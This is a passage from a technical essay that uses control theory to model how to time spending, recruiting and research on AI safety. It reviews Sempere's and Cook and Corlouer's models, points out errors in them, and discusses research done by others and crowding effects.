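−d*a*/d*t* = *a* × *gs* + *b* × (1 − *s*).

Here *P*′(*R*) is the slope of the returns curve. As each possible deadline passes, research can no longer help with it, so the price of research falls by what research would have been worth at that deadline. The price at any date is therefore the marginal value of research summed over all later deadlines, as in the formula for an uncertain deadline. As time passes, a researcher's price falls by the value of the recruits or research she produces.

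Only two terms of *H* contain *s*, which gives a simple switching condition. Everyone should recruit when *ga* is greater than *b* and do research when *ga* is less than *b*. If *ga* equals *b* for a while, the best schedule can divide labor between recruiting and research. In other words, recruiting one person takes 1/*g* researcher-years, so recruiting is worthwhile as long as a researcher is worth more than 1/*g* researcher-years of finished research. With a known deadline *τ* years away, a researcher who does only research is worth *τ* researcher-years, which gives the earlier rule of switching to research when 1/*g* years remain.

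### When waiting always looks better

Suppose returns are linear, so every researcher-year adds the same amount to the chance of success, and the hazard rate *h* is constant. A researcher can then always expect 1/*h* more years of work before the deadline, and recruiting her takes 1/*g* researcher-years. If *g* is greater than *h*, recruiting is better than doing research, both today and at every later date.

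For illustration, let one founder recruit for *S* years and then switch everyone to research. By the deadline, the community can expect to have done

exp((*g* − *h*)*S*)/*h*

researcher-years. With a yield of 0.3 and a hazard rate of 0.1, that is 10 if she never recruits, 74 if she recruits for ten years and about 220,000 if she recruits for fifty. In the last case, there is a 99.3 percent chance that the deadline comes before anyone has done any research. Recruiting forever produces nothing at all. Every plan is therefore worse than some plan that waits longer, and no best schedule exists.

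Sempere describes the same problem in a September 2020 draft of his model of social movements. It can be better to wait *n* + 1 years than *n* years for every *n*, even though waiting forever is worse than waiting any finite number of years. He cites philosophers who would choose some large finite number, but that doesn't help a planner decide which one. Cotton-Barratt considered it obvious that movement building can't always be better than direct work, which suggests that the model is flawed.

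The problem comes from assuming linear returns, which let a tiny chance of an enormous total of research outweigh everything else, even though the probability of success can't exceed one. Any returns curve that never exceeds one removes the problem, because a plan that does no research for *S* years can't be worth more than exp(−*hS*). Capping the size of the community also removes it, as does a discount rate *ρ* high enough that *h* + *ρ* exceeds *g*.

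Logarithmic returns have no upper limit, but they grow slowly enough to restore a best schedule. Take the earlier illustration of 1,000 people and a lowest plausible difficulty of 1,000 researcher-years, and ignore any research they have already done. Among plans that recruit first and then do only research, the best switch comes after about

1/*h* − (ln(1/*h*) − 0.577)/*g* = 4.2 years,

where 0.577 is Euler's constant. Setting the logarithm's negative chances of success to zero and searching numerically gives 3.8 years. The answer also depends on how large the community is to begin with. If it had 2,000 people, the formula would give 1.9 years.

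A milder postponement can be correct. Cook and Corlouer found that the heaviest spending in their model begins after the most likely date for AGI. They thought this understandable while the movement grows faster than AGI's probability declines. A reader asked whether this counterintuitive result was a reason to reject the model. By itself it isn't, because with a constant hazard rate the most likely date is always today, so any recruiting postpones research past it.

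### Letting the schedule mix

The four-year answer assumes that everyone does the same thing at the same time, but the shadow prices allow any mixture of activities. In the next example, the 1,000 people have already done 1,000 researcher-years of research, and the aim is to maximize the expected number of times that total doubles by the deadline. The yield is still 0.3 and the hazard rate 0.1.

To divide labor for more than a moment, *ga* and *b* must stay equal as both prices fall. Solving the price equations under this condition gives three results:

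- The share of labor in research is *h*/*g*, which is one third.
- Researchers and cumulative research both grow at *g* − *h*, or 20 percent a year.
- Cumulative research stays at *h*/(*g*(*g* − *h*)), or 1.67, researcher-years for each current researcher.

This community starts with only one researcher-year of past research per researcher, which is too little for its size. The best schedule is for everyone to do research for eight months, until the ratio reaches 1.67, and then for a third of them to continue while the rest build capacity. At the start, one more researcher is worth 3.2 researcher-years of research but would take 3.3 researcher-years to recruit. A field with ten researcher-years of past research per researcher should instead recruit for about six years first.

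| Schedule | Expected doublings |
|---|---|
| Recruit for ten years, then research | 2.52 |
| Research throughout | 2.91 |
| Recruit for 2.5 years, then research | 2.97 |
| Half of labor in research throughout | 3.35 |
| One third of labor in research throughout | 3.40 |
| Research for eight months, then one third | 3.41 |

The best plan that recruits first and then switches hardly improves on doing research throughout. The community does no new research in the early years, when the deadline is most likely, and stops growing after the switch. Each doubling adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success until that chance reaches one, so the best schedule gains four or five points over research throughout. Almost all of that gain comes from dividing the labor. A planner who chose half instead of a third would lose very little.

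### Finding the schedule by computer

Once a model includes decaying relevance, a changing hazard rate or a shortage of mentors, there is usually no formula for the prices. A common numerical method, called shooting, finds them by trial and error.

1. Guess today's price of a researcher and of a researcher-year of research.
2. Move forward in small steps, perhaps a month at a time. At each step, set *s* by the switching condition, then update the stocks and the prices.
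3. At the last possible deadline, check whether both prices have fallen to zero, apart from the value that research still has at that deadline itself.
4. Adjust the guesses and repeat.

A negative marginal value would mean that extra research or an extra researcher does harm, so the guess was too low. A marginal value that stays too high includes benefits that would not be realized at any possible deadline. If there is no last possible deadline, each stock's marginal value times its size must shrink to zero over time. This transversality condition rules out plans that keep recruiting people who never do any research.

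Shooting works badly when the best schedule divides labor between research and recruiting, as in the illustration. The two sides of the switching condition are then equal, so a tiny error in either price makes the method assign everyone to one activity. It is often easier to have a general-purpose optimizer choose each year's share directly, then use the prices to check its answer.

A schedule can pass the check without being the best. Suppose the community has no past research and faces the S-shaped curve from earlier, which is flat at zero. If it never does any research, one more researcher-year adds nothing, so the price of research and the price of a researcher are both zero at every date. This schedule satisfies the switching condition and the end condition, but no schedule could be worse. Comparing the result with a few simple schedules, such as research throughout, would expose the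 mistake. Starting the search from several guesses also helps.

This can't happen with logarithmic returns and the equations above, because the curve flattens steadily and both stocks respond in proportion to the number of people assigned to each task. A schedule that meets all the conditions is therefore the best one.

### Sempere's model of money and members

A social movement also has to decide how much money to save. The forum post *movement building and investing to give later* used a very simple model to compare investing with spending on recruitment. Trammell agreed that the model illustrated the point but thought control theory would probably be a better tool. Sempere (2021) applied control theory in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, a project Trammell mentored.

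The movement in this model has money *M* and members *L*. It spends *x* a year on direct work and *y* on recruiting. A share *k* of its members do direct work, a share *s* recruit, and the rest earn money to donate. In the fullest available draft, from March 2021, Sempere uses these equations, rewritten here with other symbols:

d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x* − *y* + *wL*(1 − *k* − *s*)

d*L*/d*t* = *B* × (*y*^*m* × (*sL*)^(1 − *m*))^*φ* − *δL*.

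The rate of return *r* and the attrition rate *δ* are as before, and *w* is what a member can earn and donate in a year. *B* measures how easy it is to recruit, and *m* is the weight of money in recruiting. Recruiting has diminishing returns because *φ* is below 1. *w* and *B* may grow over time. If the last bracket in the first equation is negative, the movement is hiring outside workers instead of sending members out to earn.

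Money and labor together produce direct work, *Q*, and can only partly replace each other. The movement maximizes the total of

*Q*^(1 − *η*)/(1 − *η*)

over all future years, discounted at a rate *ρ*. The exponent *η* sets how quickly returns to direct work diminish, and a value of 1 corresponds to logarithmic returns. There is no deadline.

The shadow price of a dollar, seen from today, falls at the rate of return, because a dollar today can grow to exp(*rt*) dollars by date *t*. A member's shadow price, in dollars, is the present value of the donations she could make before leaving, which is *w*/(*r* + *δ* − *γ*) if donations grow at a rate *γ*. With a 6 percent return, 5 percent attrition and 3 percent growth, that is 12.5 years of donations at their current level.

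Sempere's September 2020 version uses the expression above in its rule for recruitment spending, but the later March draft has the discount rate *ρ* in place of *r* − *γ*. Substituting both into the March draft's own price equation shows that the September version is right. With the draft's example values, the error raises a member's worth to 18 years of donations and nearly doubles recommended spending on recruitment, but it doesn't affect the growth rates.

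### Growth in the long run

The draft looks for balanced growth, in which each quantity eventually grows at its own constant rate. In its main example the discount rate is 0.5 percent and *η* is 1.1. Spending on direct work then grows at

(*r* − *ρ*)/*η* = 5 percent a year,

the same rate as in Frank Ramsey's 1928 model of saving, which has no recruiting. Membership grows at

(growth of *B* + *φm* × growth of *w*)/(1 − *φ*),

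or about 3 percent a year, and recruitment spending at about 6 percent.

Because these rates differ, the movement almost always ends up putting nearly all its labor into either direct work or recruiting, which Sempere calls "asymptotic single-mindedness". Which of the two it favors can depend on very small differences. In the example, it favors direct work at a discount rate of 0.5 percent and recruiting above 0.54 percent. A movement with a higher discount rate does more of its direct spending early, so this spending grows more slowly and recruiting eventually overtakes it.

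Nobody could estimate a discount rate that precisely, and the choice would take a very long time to matter. At 0.5 percent, the share of labor in direct work would take about 1,900 years to double. The draft also compares the best path with a rule of thumb that divides labor equally and spends about 1 percent of the movement's money a year. The input that limits direct work grows at 3.0 percent a year on the best path and 2.7 percent under the rule. Over 20 years, that difference in growth adds only about 6 percent to the input.

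The November 2021 summary reaches a different conclusion about the size of a patient movement, meaning one whose discount rate is below *r* − *γη*, where *γ* is now the growth of labor productivity. Under assumptions about diminishing returns to recruiting that Sempere considers reasonable, the movement's membership approaches a constant, and so do the shares of members in direct work and recruiting. Spending on the two activities continues to grow at different rates, so nearly all the money eventually goes to one of them.

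Growth can stop when recruitment rises more slowly than membership, because losses eventually catch up. Suppose a movement recruits ten times the square root of its membership each year and loses 5 percent of its members. With 10,000 members, it gains 1,000 and loses 500. With 40,000, it gains and loses 2,000, so it stops growing. Membership can keep growing if money can replace recruiters' time indefinitely, or if recruiting keeps getting easier, as it does in the March example. Whether a movement levels off therefore depends on facts about recruitment that can't be derived from the mathematics.

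The summary also argues that earning to give, or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, should eventually disappear from a patient movement. As money accumulates, the movement gains more by hiring outsiders and letting its own members do direct work or recruit. In a March 2020 podcast, Trammell had argued that earning to give would stay valuable because the balance of money and labor simply fluctuates. He and Sempere concluded from the model that this argument was wrong. Their conclusion applies to the long run and assumes that all members are equally able. Some people can earn far more than their direct work would be worth, and a movement with little money may need their donations for a long time.

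### Debt and rounding errors

In the March draft, the best level of recruitment spending doesn't depend on how much money the movement has. Sempere's tentative explanation is that the movement should recruit until the return on recruiting falls to the return on investments. If recruiting starts out yielding 10 percent a year and investments yield 6, the spending needed to bring recruiting's return down to 6 percent is the same for a rich movement and a poor one.

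A poor movement might have to borrow to spend that much. Without a limit on debt, the solution to the equations can even be to keep borrowing and never repay. The draft therefore adds the condition that money can't fall below zero, but doesn't work out what the movement should do once it has spent everything. Small, fast-growing movements are the most likely to reach that point.

To avoid the problem, one set of simulations gives a movement of 10,000 people \$10 trillion, which the draft calls absurdly large. The computer still has to find the right starting level of direct spending by guessing a level and shooting forward from it. If the level is too low, money piles up that nobody ever spends, and if it is too high, the movement goes bankrupt. Choosing the highest level that keeps the movement solvent until the end of the simulation doesn't work well, because the movement tends to go bankrupt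 shortly afterward. In the September draft, the share of members in direct work rises to a peak and then declines, but Sempere warns that the size and date of the peak depend heavily on the guessed starting level.

Shooting backward from a guessed end point is usually more stable, but here it failed, perhaps because of rounding. In a small test, adding the first thirty powers of seven and then subtracting them gave about minus 1.2 billion instead of zero. Very small time steps also cause errors, because each change can be too small to alter a huge total. A modeler can avoid much of this error by tracking logarithms or ratios, such as research per researcher, which stay at a manageable size while the stocks grow.

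### What a near deadline changes

Simulations of up to 10,000 years are of little use in planning for a deadline that may be ten years away. With the example values, a movement counts as patient if its discount rate is below 2.7 percent. If work after the deadline is worthless, the movement must add a hazard rate of 10 percent a year to its discount rate, which makes it far too impatient for the long-run results to apply. Under the growth formula, direct spending then starts high and falls by about 4 percent a year, instead of rising by 5 percent.

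Even that applies only to work that helps people immediately, such as the malaria nets in the summary's example, whereas safety research helps when the deadline comes. According to the summary, the model leaves out research that makes later work more productive, and the movement it describes can't lower existential risk. So the model can't show when to do safety research, although its treatment of recruiting and saving could be part of a model that does.

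Initial stocks also matter more over a short horizon, and the end conditions affect most of the schedule. Suppose the 1,000 researchers in the mixed illustration learn that the deadline will come within ten years, with the same 10 percent hazard rate until then. They should still begin with eight months of research and then keep a third of their labor on research while the rest goes to building capacity. But four and a half years in, everyone should return to research and stay there, which leaves less than four years for building capacity.

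## A full model of spending on AI safety

In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer published a model that includes both money and a deadline, unlike Sempere's model of money and members, which has no deadline, and the example with two stocks, which has no money. They also published a program that searches for the spending schedule most likely to make AGI go well. Their model is still the most complete published model of timing in AI safety, although several of its numbers are now out of date.

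The model has a single funder, who controls all the money reserved for AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research and on influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems under the community's control. Influence is the community's control over how companies develop AGI, from personal contacts to legislation.

### Money, research and influence

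Let *M* be the funder's money, *R* the stock of research and *I* the stock of influence. If the funder spends *x* million dollars a year on research and *y* million on influence, the equations with the default values are

d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x* − *y*

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*.

Money grows at the rate *r*. Doubling a year's spending on influence produces 15 percent more influence, a smaller gain than for research, because the exponent is 0.2 instead of 0.3.

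The factor *I*^0.3 makes influence easier to gain for a funder who already has some, since trust and a good reputation help a funder gain more. The general version of the research equation has a similar factor, but by default it has no effect. More research can divide a field into separate problems that newcomers can work on, but it also gives them more to learn first, and Cook and Corlouer didn't know which effect was larger.

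The factor *c* represents competition for influence over AI developers. It starts at 1 in 2015, falls to 0.6 by 2022 and eventually approaches 0.02. At that level, the same spending buys a thirtieth of the influence it bought in 2022. Influence also fades quickly, because the companies a funder influences may lose their lead. After eight years, 79 percent of a piece of research is still useful, but only 14 percent of the influence remains.

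The published model has some sign errors that anyone rebuilding it would need to correct. Cook and Corlouer subtract *λI* in the equation for influence but set *λ* at −0.25, which would make influence grow by 25 percent a year. They clearly meant decay, since they give influence a half-life of 2.8 years. Their equations for the shadow prices also lack a minus sign.

### Preparedness and the chance of success

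The two stocks combine into a single quantity called preparedness:

*S* = (*γR*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*I*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

Here *γ* is the weight of research, 0.6 by default, and *ρ* sets how easily research and influence can replace each other. If *ρ* is 1, they are perfect substitutes, and if it is very negative, whichever is scarcer limits preparedness. The default of 0.3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 1.4. With 100 units of each, preparedness is 100. With 200 units of research and no influence, it is 36, and with 200 units of influence and no research, it is 9. Cook and Corlouer regarded AI safety as mainly a technical problem, but thought that nobody could solve it in practice without influencing the developers.

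If AGI arrives when preparedness is *S*, the chance of success is

*Q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*S* − *m*))),

where *m* is the preparedness that gives an even chance and *k* sets how steep the curve is. (The copy on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, prints only the denominator, which is always greater than one and so can't be a probability.) This is another S-shaped curve. The user doesn't enter *m* directly, but gives the chance of success if AGI arrived this year, and the program works out *m* from that. The additional preparedness needed for an even chance is ln(1/*Q* − 1)/*k*, using today's *Q*.

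| Difficulty | Success if AGI came in 2022 | Steepness *k* | Extra units for an even chance | Gain from one unit in 2022 | Gain from one unit at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 | 3.8 points | 5 points |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 | 0.2 points | 1.25 points |

The first two columns of numbers are Cook and Corlouer's inputs, and the rest follow from the formula. The steepness recommended in the appendix for the 10 percent chance is 0.15, but the medium case uses 0.10.

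The funder maximizes

∫ *p*(*T*) × *Q*(*T*) × exp(−0.02*T*) d*T*,

which is the expected chance of success, discounted at 2 percent a year. At that rate, success in 2100 counts for 21 percent as much as success in 2022. The program finds the schedule numerically, using the optimal control conditions.

Some people think that AGI may go well or badly whatever anyone does. They should enter only the chance of success in the cases where preparation matters. Including the other cases would scale this chance down and add a constant, which wouldn't change the best schedule but would make it appear to help less. Suppose a better schedule raises the chance they enter, *Q*, from 20 to 23 percent, a relative gain of 15 percent. If preparation matters in only half of all cases, and AGI goes well regardless in another 30 percent, the overall chance of success rises from 40 to 41.5 percent, a relative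 gain of less than 4 percent.

### The fire alarm

The fire alarm period, the final stretch with a known deadline, is optional and lasts six months by default. To choose the default length, Cook and Corlouer imagined a leading company holding back a finished AGI system because of safety concerns, and guessed how far behind a less careful competitor would be. They thought the funder could spend only about 10 percent of the money in that time, because investments take time to sell, transactions are slow and the alarm might be false.

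During the alarm, research and influence no longer decay. The research equation becomes

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^0.05 × *R*^0.3,

so earlier research makes last-minute work more productive. For influence, the exponent on spending falls from 0.2 to 0.1, partly because companies close to AGI may become wary of outsiders.

This part of the model has a flaw. The exponent on research spending changes from 0.3 before the alarm to 0.05 during it, so the comparison between the two periods depends on the unit of money. Leaving existing research aside, \$400 million a year buys 22 percent as much research during the alarm as before it if spending is measured in millions, but 26 percent more if it is measured in billions. Keeping the exponent at 0.3 and multiplying by a constant would avoid the problem. The nine main results aren't affected, because they assume no alarm.

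### Where the numbers came from

The program has about 40 inputs. One of the two authors chose the default values after thinking about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes only five. The table lists the main default values, except those for research spending and decay.

| Input | Default | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in 2022 | \$4 billion | \$1–15 billion | A share of all effective altruist money |
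| Growth of money at first | 20% a year | 5–40% | The movement's wealth since 2015 |
| Growth of money later | 8.5% a year | 3–15% | Past returns on American shares |
| Discount rate | 2% a year | 0.5–5% | Other catastrophes and unknown risks |
| Exponent on influence spending | 0.2 | 0.1–0.5 | Projects cost anywhere from \$100,000 to \$100 million |
| Effect of existing influence | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 | Trust brings opportunities, but power invites suspicion |
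| Decay of influence | 25% a year | 15–300% | Companies rise and fall in importance |
| Lowest value of *c* | 0.02 | 0.001–0.1 | A guess about future competition |

The estimate of \$4 billion started from \$32.3 billion held by donors connected to effective altruism. More than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed the following month. Cook and Corlouer assumed that about 15 percent of the total was reserved for AI risk. They based this share on the giving of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, but they gave two figures for its spending on AI, \$157 million (about 10 percent of its total giving) and \$243.5 million (about 16 percent).

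The growth rate of 20 percent comes from the rise in donors' wealth from \$10 billion in 2015 to \$32.3 billion in mid-2022. The post gives this as 21 percent a year, but it is between 17 and 20 percent, depending on when in 2015 the period starts. Most of the growth came from a few new donors, which the model counts as a return on existing money. After a preliminary experiment with new donors arriving over time, Cook and Corlouer doubted that modeling them this way would change the advice much.

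To estimate the stocks in 2022, they assumed that the whole community had spent \$198 million on research since 2005, with annual spending growing by 25 percent a year, and \$167 million on influence since 2015, with annual spending growing by 40 percent a year. Putting those figures into the equations gives roughly 27 units of research, 7 of influence and 17 of preparedness. In the hard case, an even chance of success would therefore require almost five times the preparedness of 2022.

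### Results for nine cases

Cook and Corlouer ran the model with three levels of difficulty and three median dates for AGI. The table shows the average share of money to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. It also shows how much better the best schedule is than spending 2 percent on research and 2 percent on influence every year.

| Difficulty | Spend, median 2030 | Spend, median 2040 | Spend, median 2050 | Gain, median 2030 | Gain, median 2040 | Gain, median 2050 |
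|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% | 37.6% | 18.4% | 11.8% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% | 39.3% | 14.9% | 12.0% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% | 12.3% | 5.85% | 1.55% |

The bottom row shows ranges because the post gives inconsistent figures. For the hard case, it gives both 8 and 6 percent with a 2040 median, and 5, 6.5 and 9 percent with a 2050 median. Spending is low in both cases, but it is unclear from the post which is lower. The post also puts the gain in the middle case at around 30 percent in one place, twice the figure in its table.

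In every case, about half the money goes to research and half to influence. After 2030, spending on influence falls faster than spending on research, probably because competition makes influence expensive.

The gains are proportional increases in the discounted chance of success. In one run with the full \$4 billion, that chance was about 32 percent, so a 15 percent gain would add roughly four percentage points. The gains are modest compared with the changes in spending because the exponents are low. A funder who spends 35 percent of the money instead of 3 percent, split the same way, adds about 2.1 times as much research that year and 1.6 times as much influence.

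Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that the community was spending at most 3 percent. That estimate depends on how much capital funders had reserved for AI, which the funders had not clearly decided. Open Philanthropy had about \$17.8 billion and spent \$80 million on AI risk in 2021. If a sixth of its capital was meant for AI, as Cook and Corlouer supposed, it spent about 2.6 percent of its AI capital that year. If only a twentieth was meant for AI, it spent 9 percent, which is close to the best rate in several cases.

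*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* also treats all donors as one, but its model gives a lower best spending rate, which doesn't exceed 5 percent a year even if AGI is likely to come soon. The post describes the model as incorrect but possibly still right in the ways that matter. In both models, an earlier deadline calls for faster spending, but the best rates differ severalfold.

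The table's columns are for medians 8, 18 and 28 years away, so looking up the calendar year is the wrong way to apply it to 2026. Someone who now has a median of 2030 is outside its range. Spending has also changed. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 alone equal a quarter of the money the model started with.

### Why difficulty changes the schedule

If the problem is harder, spending should be faster when the median is 2030 but slower when it is 2040 or 2050, mostly because of the S-shaped curve.

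In the easy case, an extra unit of preparedness is already three quarters as valuable as it will ever be, so the funder has little reason to wait for a steeper part of the curve. The curve also starts to flatten after another 5.5 units. Steady spending therefore works well, and saving some money guards against AI arriving late.

In the hard case, one unit adds about 0.2 percentage points now but 1.25 points at the midpoint. Preparation is worth most when there is already a lot of it, so a funder does better by concentrating spending shortly before AGI is likely to arrive. If the median arrival date is 2030, that means spending now. Money saved until 2030 would roughly triple, but there is an even chance that AGI will arrive before then.

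With a 2050 median, waiting is better. Money saved for 20 years grows nearly tenfold, while influence bought in 2022 has almost disappeared by 2042. The funder also has a good chance of reaching the steep part of the curve later, and spending now would reduce that chance.

An even less hopeful case can reverse the advice for an early deadline. Cook and Corlouer tried a case with only a 0.1 percent chance of success if AGI came immediately, a lower discount rate, and influence that was easier to replace. The best plan was then to save for a late arrival, even with a median arrival date of 2030. Early preparation was worth so little that the funder did better by betting on more time. A planner who thinks the problem is hard therefore also has to judge whether the steep part of the curve is within reach before the likely deadline.

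### A model closer to labor

The main model is about money. Cook and Corlouer's alternate model, the one with the 50 percent decay rate, centers on capacity, *K*, a stock of things that grow, such as people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge. The community can spend capacity at a rate *x* to produce direct work, *C*, which helps immediately but soon loses its value. Besides building safety ideas into current systems, this includes asking policymakers for favors. With the default values,

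d*K*/d*t* = *rK* − *x*

d*C*/d*t* = *c* × *x*^0.3 − 0.5*C*.

Direct work decays by a factor of e every two years. Capacity grows by 40 percent a year at first and 20 percent later, about twice as fast as money in the main model. The factor *c* never falls below 0.5, because only part of direct work involves competing for influence.

The chance of success is again an S-shaped curve, now depending on *C*. Cook and Corlouer set the difficulty by the chance of success if the community spent half its capacity over one year and AGI then arrived. This chance is 50 percent in the easy case, 25 percent in the medium case and 10 percent in the hard case.

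Under the best plan, the community spends most heavily around the time AGI is likely to arrive. If the median arrival date is 2030, it should spend 5 to 10 percent of its capacity a year. If the median is 2040 or 2050, it should spend very little at first, up to around 3 percent.

The heaviest spending begins after the most likely arrival date, but that date is much earlier than the median because the model uses log-normal distributions, which rise quickly to a peak and have a long tail. In the alternate model, the percentiles that Cook and Corlouer chose put the peaks at about 2024, 2027 and 2033 for medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050. The heaviest spending could therefore begin well after the most likely date and still come before the median.

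The distributions also start at zero, so they give little probability to the first year or two. Cook and Corlouer noted that putting more probability on the next few years would raise early spending. Someone who now thinks AGI may be a year or two away should therefore not rely on the low early rates.

These rates measure something different from the main model's much higher rates of 5 to 35 percent. Hiring and training a researcher counts as spending in the main model, because it uses money, but as building capacity in the alternate model. A funder could therefore follow both models by spending 20 percent of its money each year, mostly on training and lasting research. The alternate model only weakly supports the claim that the community was spending too slowly, because its rates apply to capacity and nobody had measured how much capacity the community was using up.

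The recruiting equation from earlier can convert these rates into working time. Researchers who do direct work are not used up, but the community loses the growth they would otherwise have produced. If full-time capacity building makes a community grow by 40 percent a year, then having everyone do direct work instead means forgoing growth equal to 40 percent of capacity a year. Spending 5 to 10 percent of capacity a year therefore corresponds to about an eighth to a quarter of the community's time, and spending 3 percent to about one-thirteenth. Spending more than 40 percent would mean losing people, for instance through burnout. The equation for *K* allows this, which is more realistic for favors and goodwill than for researchers.

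Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, recommends the alternate model for individuals and teams, whose main choice is between building their abilities and using them. But he points out that many kinds of direct work also build skills that people will need near the deadline. The model assumes that direct work only uses up capacity, so its optimal schedule probably includes too little direct work early on, when people have the most to learn.

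### What the authors left out

Cook and Corlouer thought the model's most serious omission was research that other people would do anyway, especially if AGI is far away. They also acknowledged that assuming constant returns to spending was a limitation.

The main model doesn't let advances in AI speed up safety research. The paper describes this effect as unlikely to matter much, and suggests that users who disagree could turn on the fire alarm and raise the returns to research during it. That view looks weaker in 2026, now that AI agents can find working remedies for some well-defined safety problems. If a funder could use last-minute money to buy AI labor, the alarm exponent could be much closer to 1 than the default of 0.05, and saving would be more attractive than the nine cases suggest.

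The model also assumes that spending does not change when AGI arrives. Influence might delay it, for example through laws that slow development, and allowing for this in the model would shift more of the money to influence. Cook and Corlouer doubted that funders could delay an early arrival by enough to matter, but thought a late one might be easier to postpone. Spending on AI risk could also bring AGI closer by drawing attention and investment to the technology.

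The model assigns value only to success, not to a near miss that turns out better than a complete failure or to anything else the money could buy. The calculation also requires the funder to have spent everything by the model's final date, since leftover money is worth nothing.

Finally, the numerical search isn't guaranteed to find the best schedules. The gains in the table are therefore minimum figures, since a better search could only increase them. All nine schedules do beat the simple alternative of spending 4 percent a year.

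A planner can make the search easier by switching most of the model off. Without influence, decay, discounting or a fire alarm, only money, research and the S-shaped curve remain:

d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x* and d*R*/d*t* = *x*^0.3.

Adding the other features one at a time would then show which of them changes the schedule.

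## Allowing for work that others will do

In Cook and Corlouer's model, research accumulates only when the funder pays for it, but companies, universities, governments and other funders will also work on AI safety. The simplest way to allow for this is to treat their work as fixed. A planner can then ask how they might respond to the funder's spending.

### Bringing results forward

In a growing field, somebody will probably find most results eventually, so extra work today mainly makes them arrive sooner. Suppose a field has done 10,000 researcher-years of work and the total grows by 10 percent a year. The field now does 100 researcher-years of work in about five weeks, so adding that much today makes a result that is due soon arrive about five weeks earlier. A result due in ten years arrives only two weeks earlier, because by then the field does 100 researcher-years of work every two weeks.

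Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of such a speed-up in an essay on counterfactual benefits, meaning the difference between doing some work and leaving it undone. If the world will spend *R* dollars on a problem in the year it finds the solution, one extra dollar today brings the solution 1/*R* years earlier. In his example, the world spends \$5 billion a year on nuclear fusion, and success would be worth \$1,000 billion a year. If success were due this year, an extra dollar would be worth \$200. He instead assumes a 50 percent chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. With that chance and higher spending in later years taken into account, the extra dollar is worth about \$22.

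Getting a safety result two weeks earlier averts a catastrophe only if the deadline falls within those two weeks, whereas two extra weeks of fusion power are always worth something. At a constant hazard rate of 10 percent a year, the 100 researcher-years have about a 1 percent chance of averting a catastrophe this way if the result is due now, and about a 0.15 percent chance if it is due in ten years.

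This reasoning leads back to the general formula for an uncertain deadline. If others do *q*(*t*) researcher-years of research a year, one more researcher-year today brings a solution due at date *t* forward by 1/*q*(*t*) years. The deadline falls in that interval with probability *p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*). With logarithmic returns, the chance per year that the solution is due at *t* is *q*(*t*)/(*R*(*t*) × ln(*y*/*x*)), where *R*(*t*) is again cumulative research. Multiplying the two gives

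*p*(*t*) / (*R*(*t*) × ln(*y*/*x*)),

which is the formula's term for that date if research keeps its full relevance. So a planner allows for other people's work by including it in *R*(*t*). Marking the answer down again because somebody would have done the work anyway counts the same loss twice.

### When others respond

This assumes that others carry on as before. Cotton-Barratt thought this approximately right, but noted that early work can attract more people by showing that a subject is worthwhile (crowding in), or leave less for others to do, so that they turn to something else (crowding out). He expected little response in the very short term and perhaps some crowding out in the long term. He had no data on either effect and asked for some.

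The loss from crowding out depends on what the displaced researchers do instead. If ten extra researcher-years lead others to do six fewer, the field gains only four. But if those six go to another problem where they are 80 percent as valuable, the total gain is equivalent to 8.8 researcher-years in the original field. If they go into capabilities research, the extra work could do harm.

The direct and growth models in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report give the two ends of a range for crowding in. Suppose the 100 researcher-years in the illustration are added and the field grows until its total reaches 100,000, about 24 years later. In the direct model, the extra work attracts nobody, so the field is still 100 researcher-years ahead, which by then is less than four days' progress. In the growth model, the field stays 1 percent ahead, so its lead is 1,000 researcher-years, or still five weeks'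 progress. This requires the original 100 to have brought in another 900.

A planner can choose a point in between by estimating *w*, the share of the field's growth that comes from its own earlier work. If the field grows by a factor of *G*, the original addition grows by a factor of *G*^*w*. If *w* is one half, the 100 researcher-years become about 316, and the lead is 12 days. Nobody has measured *w* for AI safety. Most of the recent growth in safety papers came from outside the dedicated field, so *w* may be low, or the dedicated field may have been good at attracting outsiders.

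Cotton-Barratt concluded that work aimed at a late deadline is useful mainly because it attracts attention and further work, and that people should choose such work largely for that purpose. A paper that helps newcomers start working on a subject may therefore be worth more than a better result that nobody can build on.

AI companies can also respond by changing the deadline. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, anywhere from a pause to full speed, while the level of capability that is safe rises at a fixed rate. If the firms always stay exactly at that level, research that raises it a month ahead of schedule lets them build more capable AI a month earlier, and the risk doesn't change. If they race at full speed regardless, the whole month goes toward safety. Extra research therefore lowers the risk most when it doesn't affect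 how fast companies develop AI, although people get the benefits of AI sooner when companies stay at the safe level and speed up as it rises.

Whether firms hold back depends partly on how dangerous the race is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms in this position, which can go on racing forever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high. Research that makes a race less dangerous without making it safe might therefore prolong the race, which no model with a fixed deadline can show. In Fudenberg and Koh's work, restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

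### Adding outside research to a model

Cook and Corlouer wrote that, as a first approximation, a funder can ignore outside research if there is little of it, and that the funder's own schedule hardly matters if there is a lot. Their model leaves out outside research, which they considered its biggest weakness. They suggested two rough corrections, both using settings already in the program.

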